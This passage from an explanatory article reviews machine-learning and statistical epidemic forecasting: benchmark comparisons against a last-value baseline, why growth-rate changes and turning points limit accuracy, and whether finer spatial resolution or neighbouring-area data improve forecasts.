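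The win rate may slightly understate the models' performance. In the Australian data, 52% of the values are zero. During a long run of zeros the baseline is exactly right every day, so a model that forecasts 0.2 cases loses each time, even though the difference doesn't matter in practice. The RMSE results do not have this problem, and they were also poor.

#### Failure during outbreaks

Lyu and colleagues then scored only the periods in which cases were rising significantly. All but two methods did significantly worse than the baseline, with errors up to 12% higher, even though the baseline lags behind any rise and should be easy to beat there. The spatial methods did especially badly.

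All the methods strongly underpredicted during outbreaks and slightly overpredicted the rest of the time. During a month-long COVID-19 outbreak in Missouri around New Year's Eve, for example, several methods forecast only a small increase, and others detected the outbreak only near its end.

A simple model shows how a forecast can do worse than repeating the last value. The ARIMA version in the benchmark forecasts:

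next value = average + φ × (last value − average)

Here φ is a number the model estimates from past data, usually a little below 1. If the average is 40 cases, the last value is 80 and φ is 0.9, the forecast is 40 + 0.9 × 40 = 76. The forecast is closer to the average than the last value was because most high counts in the training data eventually fell. If cases instead rise to 100, the model misses by 24 and the baseline by 20. Neural networks are more flexible, but they also train mostly on ordinary weeks, and forecasting near the average is usually the best way to reduce their training error.

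#### Zeros, outliers and epidemic structure

Lyu and colleagues looked for causes by excluding zeros and outliers from the scoring, and many methods improved by 10–25%. On US COVID-19 cases, the best version of the models then beat the baseline at nearly every horizon, though this did not happen on every dataset. Some of the excluded values come from reporting problems, such as an agency publishing nothing on Sunday and two days of cases on Monday, and forecasters should not be blamed much for missing those.

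But the filter may also remove real surges. It rejects values far outside the middle half of the data. If the data followed a bell curve, this rule would exclude about 0.7% of observations, but in most of the benchmark's datasets, between 6% and 11% of values were outliers. Epidemic counts have a long upper tail, so some of these outliers were probably true peaks. Part of the improvement may therefore come from dropping the days when a good forecast mattered most.

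The researchers also tried adding knowledge about epidemics to the models. Some additions supplied the day of the week or week of the year as an input, or excluded zeros and outliers from training. These reduced RMSE by more than 20% for some combinations of method and dataset. Others pushed the model towards equations of disease spread, such as those in the susceptible–infectious–recovered model, and their gains were often 5–15%. No addition helped in every case, and adding one without checking its effect made a model worse more often than better.

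Choosing the best combination of additions for each method and dataset reduced RMSE by 9% on average. Some methods then beat the baseline, but many still did not, even though the test was generous. It assumed that a forecaster would know in advance which additions would work, which is one of the weaknesses described above.

#### Removing the map

The last experiment tested whether the spatial models would do better if they made better use of geography. Lyu and colleagues gave an AI system called TusoAI 24 hours to write and improve a forecasting model, and told it to use information about which regions border one another. It tried more than 250 ways of representing this information. TusoAI developed the model on the influenza data alone, and the researchers then tested the model on all 11 datasets.

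The new model beat the baseline on six. But when the researchers removed everything that used the map of neighbours, the model kept much of its improvement and often got better. Sharing a border seems to be a poor guide to which places have similar epidemics. Two distant cities with a busy air route may have more similar epidemics than two adjacent rural states. The version without the map still learned shared patterns from all the regions, so the experiment does not show that data from other places are useless.

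The spatial models did not beat the baseline in smaller regions either. Lyu and colleagues repeated the comparison on COVID-19 cases in 295 US hospital referral regions, which are defined by where patients go for specialist care. For forecasts seven days ahead, the best spatial model's error was about 5% above the baseline's, compared with 8% at state level.

#### Where the models did better

The poor results come mainly from the COVID-19 period. A supplementary comparison divides the models' errors by the baseline's, so a score below 1 beats the baseline. Spatial models scored 1.82 on the COVID-era data, 0.87 on influenza-like illness and 0.80 on RSV. The simpler models did better on all three, scoring 1.16, 0.76 and 0.73. Both groups beat the baseline on influenza-like illness and RSV. A model can have a lower RMSE than the baseline and still beat it less than half the time, if it avoids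 the largest errors.

The short training window probably contributed to this. One hundred weeks cover nearly two flu seasons, but 100 days cover little more than three months, which may not include a complete COVID-19 wave. Lyu and colleagues repeated five of the comparisons with 200 observations. The best method's error fell by 11% on US COVID-19 cases and by 2% on influenza-like illness, did not change on two datasets, and rose by 3% on RSV. More history clearly does not always reduce error, but these figures cover only the best method on each dataset, so they do not show how much the large neural networks, which generally need the most data, would have improved.

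The last value is also not always the best simple forecast. Repeating the count from the same week a year earlier, instead of the latest count, reduced the error by 24% for influenza-like illness but nearly doubled it for respiratory deaths. A flu model that beats only the last-value baseline may therefore still be less useful than repeating last year's counts.

### Two benchmarks with different answers

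Two other benchmarks from spring 2026 are more favourable to machine learning, though neither puts it through the same test.

| | SpatialEpiBench | IDOBE | EpiCastBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 11 main datasets | 10,799 outbreaks of 13 diseases | 40 datasets, 8 diseases |
| Test of neural networks | Rolling origin, with regular retraining | Outbreaks chosen at random | One starting date for each series and horizon |
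| Last-value baseline | Yes | No | Yes, but with implausible scores |
| Best results | No method clearly beat the last value | Neural networks overall, a simple method before the peak | Pretrained models |

*IDOBE* (Adiga, Chou and colleagues, 2026) divided more than a century of surveillance records into separate waves and tested 11 models on forecasts one to four weeks ahead. Neural networks did best overall. The lowest average error was about 50% of the actual count one week ahead and 68% four weeks ahead. Exponential smoothing, a statistical method that gives the most weight to recent observations, had errors of 56% at one week and 100% at four.

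This comparison favours the neural networks. They trained on about 6,500 outbreaks, while the statistical models had only the earlier weeks of the outbreak they were forecasting. Adiga and colleagues also assigned outbreaks to training and test sets at random, not by date. A network could therefore train on one state's flu season and be tested on a neighbouring state's season from the same winter. The team also added four weeks to each end of every outbreak, so consecutive outbreaks in one place can share eight weeks of data, even if one is used for training and the other for testing.

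The way the researchers defined outbreaks makes the task easier for every model. They used a computer program to find the start and end of each wave in the complete record, and discarded any wave shorter than eight weeks. A forecaster who sees three weeks of growth does not know whether a wave has begun or the rise will soon end.

Exponential smoothing was the most accurate method before the peak, despite the neural networks' advantages. This agrees with SpatialEpiBench, where there was also much less reason to use complex models while cases were rising.

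*EpiCastBench* seems to contradict *SpatialEpiBench* directly. Panja, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 15 models, and two pretrained ones, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, were the most accurate. Their average ranks on short-range forecasts were 2.0 and 2.4, compared with 5.7 for the next best model. The "Naive" model, which they describe as repeating the last observation, had the highest median error at every range.

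The Naive model in EpiCastBench does not appear to forecast the last observed value. On COVID-19 in Belgium, its RMSE at seven days was 291 cases, while 13 of the other 14 models had errors between 4 and 14. The test came at the end of the record, in autumn 2023. A last-value forecast could be wrong by 291 only if counts had suddenly changed by hundreds, and nearly every other model would have had to predict that change. More likely, the Naive model forecast something like the average daily count over the whole pandemic, which was much higher. If so, EpiCastBench does not show that any model beats a last-value forecast.

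Its main error measure divides a model's error by the average change from one observation to the next in the training data. Chronos-2 scored 0.025 on the Belgian data, so its error was one fortieth of that average change. But the training data included the enormous waves of 2020 to 2022, which raised the average, and the test took place in a calm week. A forecast that simply repeated the last observed value might have scored just as well.

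The advantage of the pretrained models over the other neural networks is more believable, because all were tested on the same data. But the other networks ran mostly on default settings, and each series was tested from only one starting date per horizon. Older methods often did better on mosquito-borne diseases, where outbreaks are more sudden. Panja and colleagues also found that these methods could be more accurate on short records with many zeros. SpatialEpiBench included no pretrained models, so it is not known whether, in a rolling test, they would beat a forecast that repeats the last value.

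### Why systems in use may do better

Defenders of forecasting can fairly object that SpatialEpiBench tested its models under the conditions that suit them least, because it mostly used short, noisy records one at a time. Lyu and colleagues gave each model one stream of data and a map of neighbours, leaving out mobility and other richer inputs because these are not available for every place and period. *Transfer Learning using 66 Diseases for Disease Forecasting Applications* (2026) reports that models relying on a single stream are brittle when records are short or noisy, and that recent leading models have improved by combining several reporting systems for the same disease.

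The benchmark also scored only single-number forecasts, so good prediction intervals did not improve a model's score. It included no ensembles, although these have the best record in real-time use. Twelve FluSight models beat the baseline in every jurisdiction in 2025–26, which would be very hard to explain if no model could beat a forecast that repeats the last observed value.

Testing on finalised data could affect the comparison with the last-value baseline in either direction. Real forecasters work with incomplete reports, which makes their task harder. But incomplete reports also make the baseline less accurate, because it repeats the newest and least complete figure, and a system that corrects for missing reports could gain an advantage over it.

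The sceptical argument is therefore much stronger against retrospective studies of new neural networks than against established forecasting hubs. A health department has almost no reason to use a model that was tested on randomly split data and not compared with a last-value baseline. SpatialEpiBench does not overturn FluSight's record, which is a different kind of evidence. But hubs also have trouble with outbreaks, and the FluSight ensemble's intervals missed the rise in late December 2025.

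## The case that epidemics themselves limit forecasting

Some researchers think the worst forecasting errors come more from the epidemics than from the models. A model that closely fits past data and has been tested fairly will still fail if the disease begins to spread faster or slower than it did in those data. The FluSight ensemble missed turns in the winter of 2025–26, which fits this explanation because the epidemic's growth was changing at those times.

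### How a small change in growth becomes a large error

While an epidemic grows at a constant rate r per day, the number of cases after t days is:

cases = starting cases × e^(r × t)

Suppose a region has 100 new cases a day. A model fitted to recent weeks estimates r at 0.05, so cases would double about every 14 days. But a new variant has just raised r to 0.08, and cases now double about every 9 days.

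| Days ahead | Forecast (r = 0.05) | Actual (r = 0.08) | Actual ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 142 | 175 | 1.23 |
| 14 | 201 | 306 | 1.52 |
| 28 | 406 | 939 | 2.32 |

The last column equals e^(0.03 × t), so it depends only on the error in the growth rate and the number of days. Doubling the forecast horizon squares the factor. A hospital could absorb the resulting error after one week, but after four weeks the same growth-rate error could leave it without more than half the beds it needs.

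Forecast errors are larger at turning points. If the daily growth rate changes from 0.05 to −0.05 just after the forecast is made, the model forecasts 406 cases after 28 days but 25 occur, so the forecast is 16 times too high. The last-value baseline forecasts 100, which is four times too high. A model that has correctly estimated the recent trend can therefore do much worse than one that assumes no trend.

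Growth rates are also sensitive to changes in transmission. In the susceptible–infectious–recovered model, the growth rate is β × S / N − γ, or transmission minus recovery. If nearly everyone is susceptible, β = 0.15 and γ = 0.1 give a growth rate of 0.05. Raising β by 20%, to 0.18, raises the growth rate by 60%, to 0.08. Cutting β by a third, to 0.10, stops the growth.

### What changes the growth rate

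Immunity slows an epidemic by reducing S, the number of susceptible people. People change β, the transmission rate, when they stay at home because they hear hospitals are full, or when they gather for a holiday. Governments change it by closing schools. A new variant may spread more easily, or it may evade immunity and make recovered people susceptible again. Many respiratory diseases also spread more easily in winter.

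Several of these causes can act at once and may be impossible to separate even afterwards. In August 2025, CDC expected COVID-19 hospital admissions to peak that winter at about the previous winter's level or higher. They peaked at 2.0 per 100,000 people a week, compared with 4.2 the winter before. CDC's possible explanations include immunity from a large summer wave, the absence of a new variant that strongly evades immunity, milder infections and less testing. Its scenario models were more accurate on timing. Their median peak date was January 10, and the peak came in the week ending January 4.

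This outlook came from expert judgement and scenarios, but a machine-learning model would have had the same problem, because each winter provides only one example of how these causes combine.

A model also cannot learn from a change that has not yet affected its data. Suppose two towns have had identical case counts for the past three months, and one will close its schools tomorrow. A model that uses only case counts will make the same forecast for both. If the closure works, the forecast will be wrong for at least one of them, however much data the model trained on. Even after the schools close, the counts will take a while to respond, because people infected earlier will still be falling ill and getting tested.

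Developers could add school closures as an input, but this helps only if the town has announced the closure and the training data contain enough similar closures to show their effect. Other behaviour is harder to include. *Epidemic tracking and forecasting*, a review of lessons from the pandemic, points out that public data do not measure whether people follow official advice, although surveys and mobility reports come closest to doing so.

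### Forecasts during rapid change

The largest test of this view comes from the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases, made one to four weeks ahead for counties, states and the whole country. They divided the epidemic into periods of increase, peak, decrease and low activity, using estimates of how many people each case infected.

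Most models did worst while cases were rising and next worst while they were falling. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, coverage of the 95% intervals fell below 50%. In November 2020, even the ensemble's forecasts for the following week had coverage this low. The CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021, after repeated periods of low coverage. In the last set, the actual number of cases was outside the ensemble's 95% interval in most places at every horizon.

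Many models continued the recent trend for too long. The models predicted an increase more often for peak weeks than for weeks when the epidemic was still growing. Only three of the 26 models assumed that behaviour would change during the forecast period.

Bad data do not seem to explain these results. Lopez and colleagues repeated the analysis without the weeks whose counts health agencies had later revised, and got essentially the same results. Removing outliers also made little difference.

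But the low coverage is partly the modellers' fault. If an epidemic is hard to predict, a good forecaster should give intervals wide enough to still contain about 95% of outcomes, so low coverage is a sign of overconfidence. Lopez and colleagues found that the last-value baseline beat most teams during increases and decreases only because its intervals were wider.

One entry, LNQ-ens1, beat the baseline and had close to 95% coverage in every phase. It combined three machine-learning models, using weights its team chose by hand each week. The team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta wave, so it did not forecast two of the hardest periods. Its results are therefore limited evidence that better modelling could have solved the problem.

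The limit also depends on what is being forecast. Forecasts of COVID-19 deaths were generally more accurate than forecasts of cases. Deaths follow cases by several weeks, so many of the people who would die during the forecast period had already tested positive, whereas case forecasts have no such early signal. According to an evaluation of European forecasts quoted in an online post, *my frustration with covid forecasting*, a case forecast more than two weeks ahead remains valid only if transmission and detection stay stable, because one case typically leads to the next in less than a week. Many of the people who will infect others in the fourth week have not yet caught the virus when the forecast is made.

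The same difficulty appears with better-calibrated forecasts. The German forecasts for 2024–25 that Schienle described had generally reliable intervals, but many models predicted curves that were too flat and peaked too early. For hospital admissions with severe respiratory infections, some models predicted a peak in late January, but the actual peak came in mid-February. Forecasts can make this error and still be well calibrated over a season, because a wide interval can contain the outcome even when its median is already falling. But a hospital manager who looked only at the median might have concluded two or three weeks too early that the worst was over.

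Australian COVID-19 forecasts erred in the other direction. In *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia’s pandemic response*, which covers 2020 to 2022, the ensemble tended to predict much larger peaks than occurred, although its intervals could be wide enough to include the actual peaks. No simple correction, such as lowering every forecast near a peak, would fix both the German and Australian errors.

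### Why turning points are hard to date

Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, argue that nobody can precisely forecast when an epidemic will peak while it is still growing. They add a fourth group to the susceptible–infectious–recovered model, consisting of susceptible people who are confined at home. Susceptible people enter confinement at a rate of q per day, and confined people leave it at a rate of p. If few people have caught the disease, the share of uninfected people still in circulation eventually settles at:

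p / (p + q)

A lockdown cuts transmission to a fixed share of its original rate. If the new rate is low enough, the epidemic shrinks. Otherwise, it slows for a while and then continues to grow at a lower rate. Growth slows at first in both cases, so an early slowdown does not prove that the lockdown will succeed.

In Castro and colleagues' model of Spain, a small change in p could determine whether the lockdown worked. They estimated β at 0.425 per day, q at 0.062, p at 0.007, and the rate at which infected people recover or die at 0.021. With these values, about 10% of uninfected people would remain in circulation, but the epidemic would shrink only if that share were below 0.021 / 0.425, or 4.9%. If p were 0.002 instead, the share would be 3% and the lockdown would work.

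The model's equations give nearly the same curve for both values of p at first. Eighteen days after confinement begins, the numbers of active cases differ by about 8%, which would be hard to detect in noisy daily reports. After 90 days, the larger epidemic is six times the size of the other and still growing, while the smaller one has been shrinking for four weeks.

On real data up to March 29, 2020, the model gave a 26% chance that Spain's measures would bring the epidemic to a peak. Cases peaked around April 18, but this does not show that the forecast was wrong. Events with a 26% chance often happen, and the forecast assumed that the existing measures would continue, whereas Spain tightened its lockdown on March 30. Even with data from three weeks after the peak, the estimated date on which active cases would fall below 1,000 varied by about three months.

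Castro and colleagues then fitted the model to error-free data generated from its own equations. The possible futures still spread out quickly, so they conclude that bad data are not the cause. This conclusion goes a little too far, because their fitting method allows for noise, as it must with real counts, whereas someone who knew that the data and equations were perfect could in principle calculate the future exactly. The fit also gave only a 3% chance that the simulated epidemic was under control, and it was not, so the direction was fairly certain and the uncertainty was mainly about the size.

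The argument is strongest near the threshold between success and failure, where a tiny error in p changes the outcome. It assumes that everyone mixes alike and that p and q stay constant, which makes forecasting easier than it is in practice. It counts against predicting a single date for a peak, but Castro and colleagues accept forecasts that give probabilities for different outcomes, as FluSight and RespiCast do.

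Chance adds uncertainty when few people are infectious. *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* shows mathematically that the final size of such an outbreak can be very uncertain even if the forecaster knows the rates of infection and recovery exactly.

### Measuring predictability without a model

Castro's argument depends on a particular model. *On the predictability of infectious disease outbreaks* (Scarpino and Petri, 2019) instead uses permutation entropy, which measures how regular a time series is from the order of its values.

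The 12-week wave in the earlier example of random splitting shows how it works. Its counts were 10, 14, 20, 30, 44, 62, 80, 92, 96, 88, 72 and 54. They contain ten overlapping runs of three weeks, and the values in each run can come in six possible orders, such as lowest–middle–highest. Here seven runs rise throughout, two fall throughout, and one rises and then falls. The entropy, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is:

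H = −(sum of p × ln p over the orders that occur) / ln 6

Here p is the share of runs with each order: 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. H is 0.45, so predictability, defined as 1 − H, is 0.55. Steady growth would have a predictability of 1. A long series of random numbers would have a predictability close to 0, because all six orders would be about equally common.

Scarpino and Petri applied the measure to weekly US state data for nine diseases, including influenza, measles and dengue, using series of various lengths. Most single outbreaks were fairly predictable, but predictability fell as the series grew longer. In a system with fixed rules, it should stay the same or improve with more data, so they infer that the rules change. Measles supports this, because its case counts became less predictable after vaccination began. The drop in cases alone does not explain that change, since permutation entropy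 ignores the size of the counts.

The model with the lowest average error over 20 years may not be the best one for forecasting next month if the disease now spreads differently.

The finding that single outbreaks are predictable is compatible with Castro's, though it sounds more encouraging. In the 12-week wave, only one of the ten runs rises and then falls. The long rise makes the series look regular, and a forecaster who always predicted that the recent direction would continue would usually be right but would miss the turn. Permutation entropy also treats a rise from 10 to 11 to 12 the same as one from 10 to 100 to 1,000, though a hospital would need very different numbers of beds.

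Scarpino and Petri measured regularity in case counts alone, so they did not prove that no forecast could do better. Other data, such as travel records or virus samples, might explain changes that look random in the counts. Some of the irregularity may also come from surveillance. *Predictability limit of partially observed systems* reports that entropy rises when the data include only some of the infections, so better reporting could remove part of the measured limit.

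### The comparison with weather

Moran and colleagues (2016) argue in *Epidemic forecasting is messier than weather forecasting* that disease is harder to predict than weather, mainly because of human behaviour. Weather forecasting is the usual example of a hard prediction problem that improved with better data and computers, but its models describe physical systems and use data from satellites and weather stations. Epidemic models have to describe how people meet, using clinical reports and internet data that record this only indirectly.

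The comparison is an argument by analogy, so it does not set a maximum horizon for disease forecasts. It also combines permanent obstacles with ones that money could reduce. A later review, *Forecasting Zoonotic Infectious Disease Response to Climate Change*, lists data, behaviour and funding as the three main obstacles to repeating the success of weather forecasting. More testing and faster reports would improve the data, but forecasters still would not know how people will behave in three weeks' time.

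### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike a storm, an epidemic may weaken because it was forecast, if people believe the forecast and avoid one another. Record and Pershing (2020), in *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics*, added this effect to a susceptible–infectious–recovered model by making the rate of contact between people fall as either the current number of infections or the forecast peak rose.

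Compared with no response, the peak was about 8% lower when people responded quickly to current infections and about 12% lower when they responded to the forecast. Forecasts that were too high reduced the peak further, and forecasts that were too low made it higher. The percentages depend on assumptions about how strongly people react, so they are illustrations rather than estimates for a real disease.

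Forecasts are hard to score when people change their behavior in response to them. Suppose a city would have 1,200 hospital admissions next month with no forecast, and that people respond to a published forecast by preventing one admission for every two it predicts. A forecast of 1,000 then results in 700 admissions, and a forecast of 600 results in 900. Only a forecast of 800 is accurate. A score based on error would rank the forecast of 1,000 below the forecast of 800 because it was off by 300, even though it led to 100 fewer admissions.

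Officials should still not exaggerate. Record and Pershing note that trust builds up over a series of forecasts, and people may ignore the next one if the last was much too high. A better option is a projection, which states what would happen under a given set of measures. In 2020, Imperial College London projected that millions of people could die without social distancing. Governments acted, so nobody observed the epidemic without distancing, and we cannot tell from the lower death toll whether the projection was right.

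Most routine flu forecasts probably do little to change the outcomes they predict. A hospital may respond to a forecast by adding nurses, but that does not change how many people catch flu, and many of those who will enter hospital next week are already infected. The effect matters more for longer-range forecasts in a pandemic, when governments may act on them and the public pays attention.

### Whether better models can adapt

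The simplest remedy is to retrain often. Scarpino told Northeastern University's news site that beyond some period of time, accurate forecasts require new data and retrained models. Suppose the model in the earlier example estimates growth as the average over the past 14 days. A week after growth rises from 0.05 to 0.08, the estimate is 0.065, and a 28-day forecast is too low by a factor of 1.52, compared with 2.32 without retraining. After two weeks the estimate reaches 0.08, provided that growth has not changed again. Averaging over fewer days lets the estimate adjust faster, but a few unusual days can then distort it more.

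Regularly updating models has had mixed results in practice. LNQ-ens1, which adjusted its weights every week, had the best record in most of the comparisons by Lopez and colleagues, who could not tell whether the adjustments were the reason. A Forecast Hub ensemble that weighted models by their recent performance did no better than the simple median. In SpatialEpiBench, the models still underpredicted outbreaks despite regular retraining.

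Hybrid models add knowledge about epidemics that recent data may not yet show. Gibson, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation*, developed a correction called epimodulation, which represents the way an epidemic uses up susceptible people:

corrected forecast = original forecast × e^(−θ × total forecast so far)

Suppose a model forecasts 100, 120, 144 and 173 admissions over the next four weeks, and θ is 0.001. The total through the second week is 220, so the correction multiplies that week's forecast of 120 by e^(−0.22), giving 96. The four corrected forecasts are 90, 96, 100 and 101, which level off instead of rising steadily. The method chooses the θ that would have most reduced the errors of earlier forecasts in the same place.

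Gibson and colleagues tested the correction retrospectively on three statistical models of US hospital admissions. It reduced average error by 8% to 13% for COVID-19 and by 18% to 23% for influenza. During the first Omicron wave, average error fell by 19% to 23%. The correction also reduced the error of the Forecast Hub's ensemble by 5% overall and by 10% before and during peaks.

These gains are useful for such a simple change, and most came at longer horizons. For COVID-19, the correction reduced one model's error by 4% at seven days and 12% at 28 days, but it made another model's seven-day forecasts 2% worse. It requires data from an earlier wave, so it helps little at the start of a new disease.

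A more basic problem is that the correction can only lower a forecast. It would help models that overshoot peaks, as the Australian ensemble did, but not the German models that predicted a downturn too early or the COVID-19 case forecasts that were too low while cases were rising. Gibson and colleagues recommend testing the method on past data before using it in a real outbreak.

Developers can also train a neural network on simulated epidemics. They can generate far more outbreaks than any health agency has recorded, varying the transmission rate, lockdowns and new variants. This could help with a disease that has few recorded outbreaks, and it could teach the network that a slowing epidemic sometimes speeds up again. But the network can learn only the kinds of change that developers simulate, and it must still infer from early counts which kind is under way. In the Spanish example, two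 epidemics with opposite outcomes differed by about 8% after 18 days. Training on simulations of both would justify a wide prediction interval but would not reveal which one was happening.

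## Whether finer resolution in space and time helps

Officials ask for forecasts for small areas and short time steps. A hospital manager, for example, needs to know how many patients will arrive at one hospital next week. But counts for a single town or day vary partly by chance, while those for a whole state or country are much steadier, so modellers often find a clearer trend in coarser data. Adding up areas or days smooths out noise, but it can also hide real changes in an epidemic's growth.

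### What adding areas together hides

Suppose a district consists of two towns of equal size. Weekly hospital admissions for flu follow the same curve in both towns, rising to 100 and then falling, but town B peaks four weeks after town A.

| Week | Town A | Town B | District total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70 | 5 | 75 |
| 6 | 100 | 30 | 130 |
| 7 | 90 | 50 | 140 |
| 8 | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| 9 | 50 | 90 | 140 |
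| 10 | 30 | 100 | 130 |
| 12 | 5 | 70 | 75 |

The district's curve is low and broad, unlike either town's. Its average per town never exceeds 70, though both towns reach 100. From week 7 to week 9, admissions fall by 44% in town A and rise by 80% in town B, but the district total does not change, so a model trained on the total would detect no growth. If each town's hospital can admit 80 flu patients a week, each will be overfull for three weeks, but the district total will stay below the combined capacity of 160.

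*Local Influenza Forecasts Outperform State-Level Forecasts in the United States* (Kim, Pasco and colleagues, 2026) compared flu in health service areas, which are groups of counties that share hospitals, with flu in the surrounding states. On average, local peaks resembled the state's in timing and size, but some came more than five weeks earlier or later, and some differed in height by a factor of up to 2.8. In 2023–24, the area around Des Moines, Iowa, peaked nine weeks before the state did.

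### Local and state forecasts for the same place

Kim and colleagues then tested whether local or state data give better local forecasts. They forecast the share of emergency department visits due to flu in 173 areas, each with more than 250,000 people, over three seasons. Their main model used gradient boosting, which adds decision trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They made one set of forecasts from each area's own data and another from its state's data, and scored both against what happened in the area.

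| Weeks ahead | Areas where the local forecast had the better WIS | Average reduction in WIS | Coverage of local 95% intervals | Coverage of state 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8% | 39.2% | 90.5% | 59.0% |
| 2 | 90.8% | 19.6% | 83.3% | 61.4% |
| 3 | 78.6% | 11.4% | 78.1% | 60.8% |
| 4 | 69.4% | 6.5% | 72.0% | 58.0% |

The gains were largest in urban areas that made up a small share of their state's population, and in states with many metropolitan areas, such as Texas and California. This makes sense, because a city with most of a state's people largely determines the state's average.

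Much of the one-week gain probably comes from knowing how much flu the area has now. If flu is twice as common across the state as in one city, a state forecast starts too high for that city. An official could correct this by scaling the state forecast to the latest local figures, but Kim and colleagues did not test this. They saw a similar pattern with a simple baseline that forecasts no change, which also suggests that the starting level matters a lot. At four weeks ahead, the local median forecast was more accurate than the state one in only 53% of areas.

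The test was also retrospective. The model forecast the 2022–23 season after training partly on data from the next two seasons, which did not exist at the time. This probably made both sets of forecasts look more accurate, so it is a bigger problem for the coverage figures than for the comparison between local and state data.

A short calculation shows why the advantage shrinks with the horizon. Let s be the typical error of a state forecast for the state itself, and let d be the typical difference between the town and the state. If the two are unrelated, the typical error when the town uses the state forecast is:

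√(s² + d²)

If s = 5 and d = 12, in cases per 10,000 people, the state forecast's error for the town is 13. A local forecast with an error of 10 is better for the town, even though that error is twice the state forecast's error for the state. For forecasts further ahead, s might rise to 20 and the local error to 23. With d unchanged, the state forecast's error for the town would then be 23.3, so the local data would bring almost no benefit.

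This distinction also explains an apparent conflict with *Multiscale influenza forecasting* (Osthus and Moran, 2021), which found that forecasts get worse at finer scales. Its model, Dante, forecast influenza-like illness for states, ten multi-state regions and the country. The mean squared error was 3.2 for states, 2.4 for regions and 1.9 for the country. Moving from the country to regions, or from regions to states, widened Dante's prediction intervals about as much as forecasting three weeks ahead instead of one. But these figures compare forecasts of different quantities. The national figure is easier to forecast, but that doesn't make it the best guide to what will happen in a particular city.

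Finer data may improve coarser forecasts. The flu model Dante averages its state forecasts, weighted by population, to produce a national forecast. Its national error was 1.9, compared with 2.2 for a leading model fitted directly to national data. Dante also came first in the 2018–19 FluSight challenge, both for its state forecasts and for its national and regional forecasts. However, Dante shared information between states and the other model did not, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the gain came from finer data.

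### Forecasts for English hospitals

Useful forecasts are possible at an even more local level. In *Comparative assessment of methods for short-term forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions*, Meakin, Abbott and colleagues (2022) studied 129 National Health Service Trusts in England, each of which typically runs one to three hospitals. They forecast daily admissions on 30 weekly dates between October 2020 and April 2021, a period that included two national lockdowns and the spread of the Alpha variant. They scored the forecasts at seven and 14 days ahead, for a total of 7,701 combinations of Trust, date and horizon.

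An ensemble averaged the forecasts of three statistical models. One used only past admissions, and another added local COVID-19 cases from a week earlier. The third spread each day's cases over the following days according to the usual delay between a reported case and an admission. Seven days ahead, the ensemble beat the last-value baseline in 128 of the 129 Trusts and on all 30 dates, with an error 29% lower overall. At 14 days its error was 24% lower, but its 90% intervals contained only 76% of outcomes.

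The model based on delays was the best single model at seven days but did worse than the baseline at 14. It relied on forecasts of local cases, which assumed that transmission would not change. When Meakin and colleagues replaced these forecasts with the cases that actually occurred, the model went from 9% worse than the baseline to 33% better. Local detail was valuable, but in real use the model was limited by the difficulty of forecasting transmission. The study did not include regional forecasts for the same Trusts, so it provides evidence that local forecasting can work but does not show whether it works better than regional forecasting.

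### Boundaries and the patterns a model learns

Models also learn different patterns when the same data are grouped into different areas. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem. It can arise from changing the size of the areas or from redrawing their boundaries while keeping the size the same.

A modeller studying a city of four neighbourhoods with equal populations might want to know whether dengue is more common where more homes store water in open tanks, which mosquitoes breed in.

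| Neighbourhood | Homes with tanks | Dengue cases per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Northwest | 20% | 4 |
| Northeast | 40% | 2 |
| Southwest | 40% | 8 |
| Southeast | 60% | 6 |

If the city reports its data for a northern and a southern district, the north has tanks in 30% of homes and 3 dengue cases per 1,000, while the south has 50% and 7, so tanks appear to go with more dengue. If the city reports for west and east instead, the west has tanks in 30% of homes and 6 cases per 1,000, while the east has 50% and 4, so tanks appear to go with less dengue. Only the district boundaries have changed. A machine-learning model trained on either pair of districts could fit its data well and still lead to bad advice about tanks.

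A related error is to assume that a pattern between regions also holds within them. Suppose a dry district averages 100 mm of rain and 20 dengue cases a month, and a wet district averages 200 mm and 60 cases. Between the districts, each extra millimetre is associated with 0.4 more cases. But suppose also that heavy rain washes away mosquito larvae, so within each district each extra millimetre is associated with 0.2 fewer cases. If the dry district's monthly rainfall rises from 80 to 120 mm, a model trained on the averages will forecast 16 more cases, but there will be 8 fewer. Training on monthly data from each district can avoid this error if the model distinguishes differences between districts from changes over time.

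Yang, Olson and Shaman (2016), in *Forecasting Influenza Outbreaks in Boroughs and Neighborhoods of New York City*, found that whether commuting data improved flu forecasts depended on the choice of areas. They used a mechanistic model, first treating each area in isolation and then linking areas by estimated commuting. The links generally improved accuracy for the city's five boroughs but reduced it for its 42 neighbourhoods, though there they helped to predict when a local outbreak would begin. A study of only one of these scales would have reached a less reliable conclusion about whether commuting data help.

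The boroughs' epidemics rose and fell almost together, with an average correlation of 0.955. Neighbourhood epidemics differed much more from one another, with correlations as low as 0.35 between some pairs. The commuting formula used only population density, distance and three estimated parameters. That may have been adequate for the 20 one-way links between boroughs but too crude for the 1,722 between neighbourhoods.

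### Whether data from neighbouring areas help

Dividing a country into more areas gives a model more neighbours to learn from. If flu is rising in one state, it may soon rise in the next. Thivierge, Rumack and Townes (2025), in *Does spatial information improve forecasting of influenza-like illness?*, tested this idea with three kinds of regression on weekly US data from 2010 to 2019. An earlier version, *Does Spatial Information Improve Influenza Forecasting?* (2024), describes the design in detail. The models trained on five flu seasons, then forecast flu in each state two weeks ahead, refitting every week for 124 weeks.

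Some versions used only the state's own recent figures. Others added whether flu had been rising, falling or flat in bordering states, in the country as a whole, or in both. The extra information improved accuracy slightly in two of the three kinds of regression but did not help on average in the third. The national trend helped about as much as the trends in bordering states, so the benefit probably came from information about overall flu activity rather than about spread between neighbouring states.

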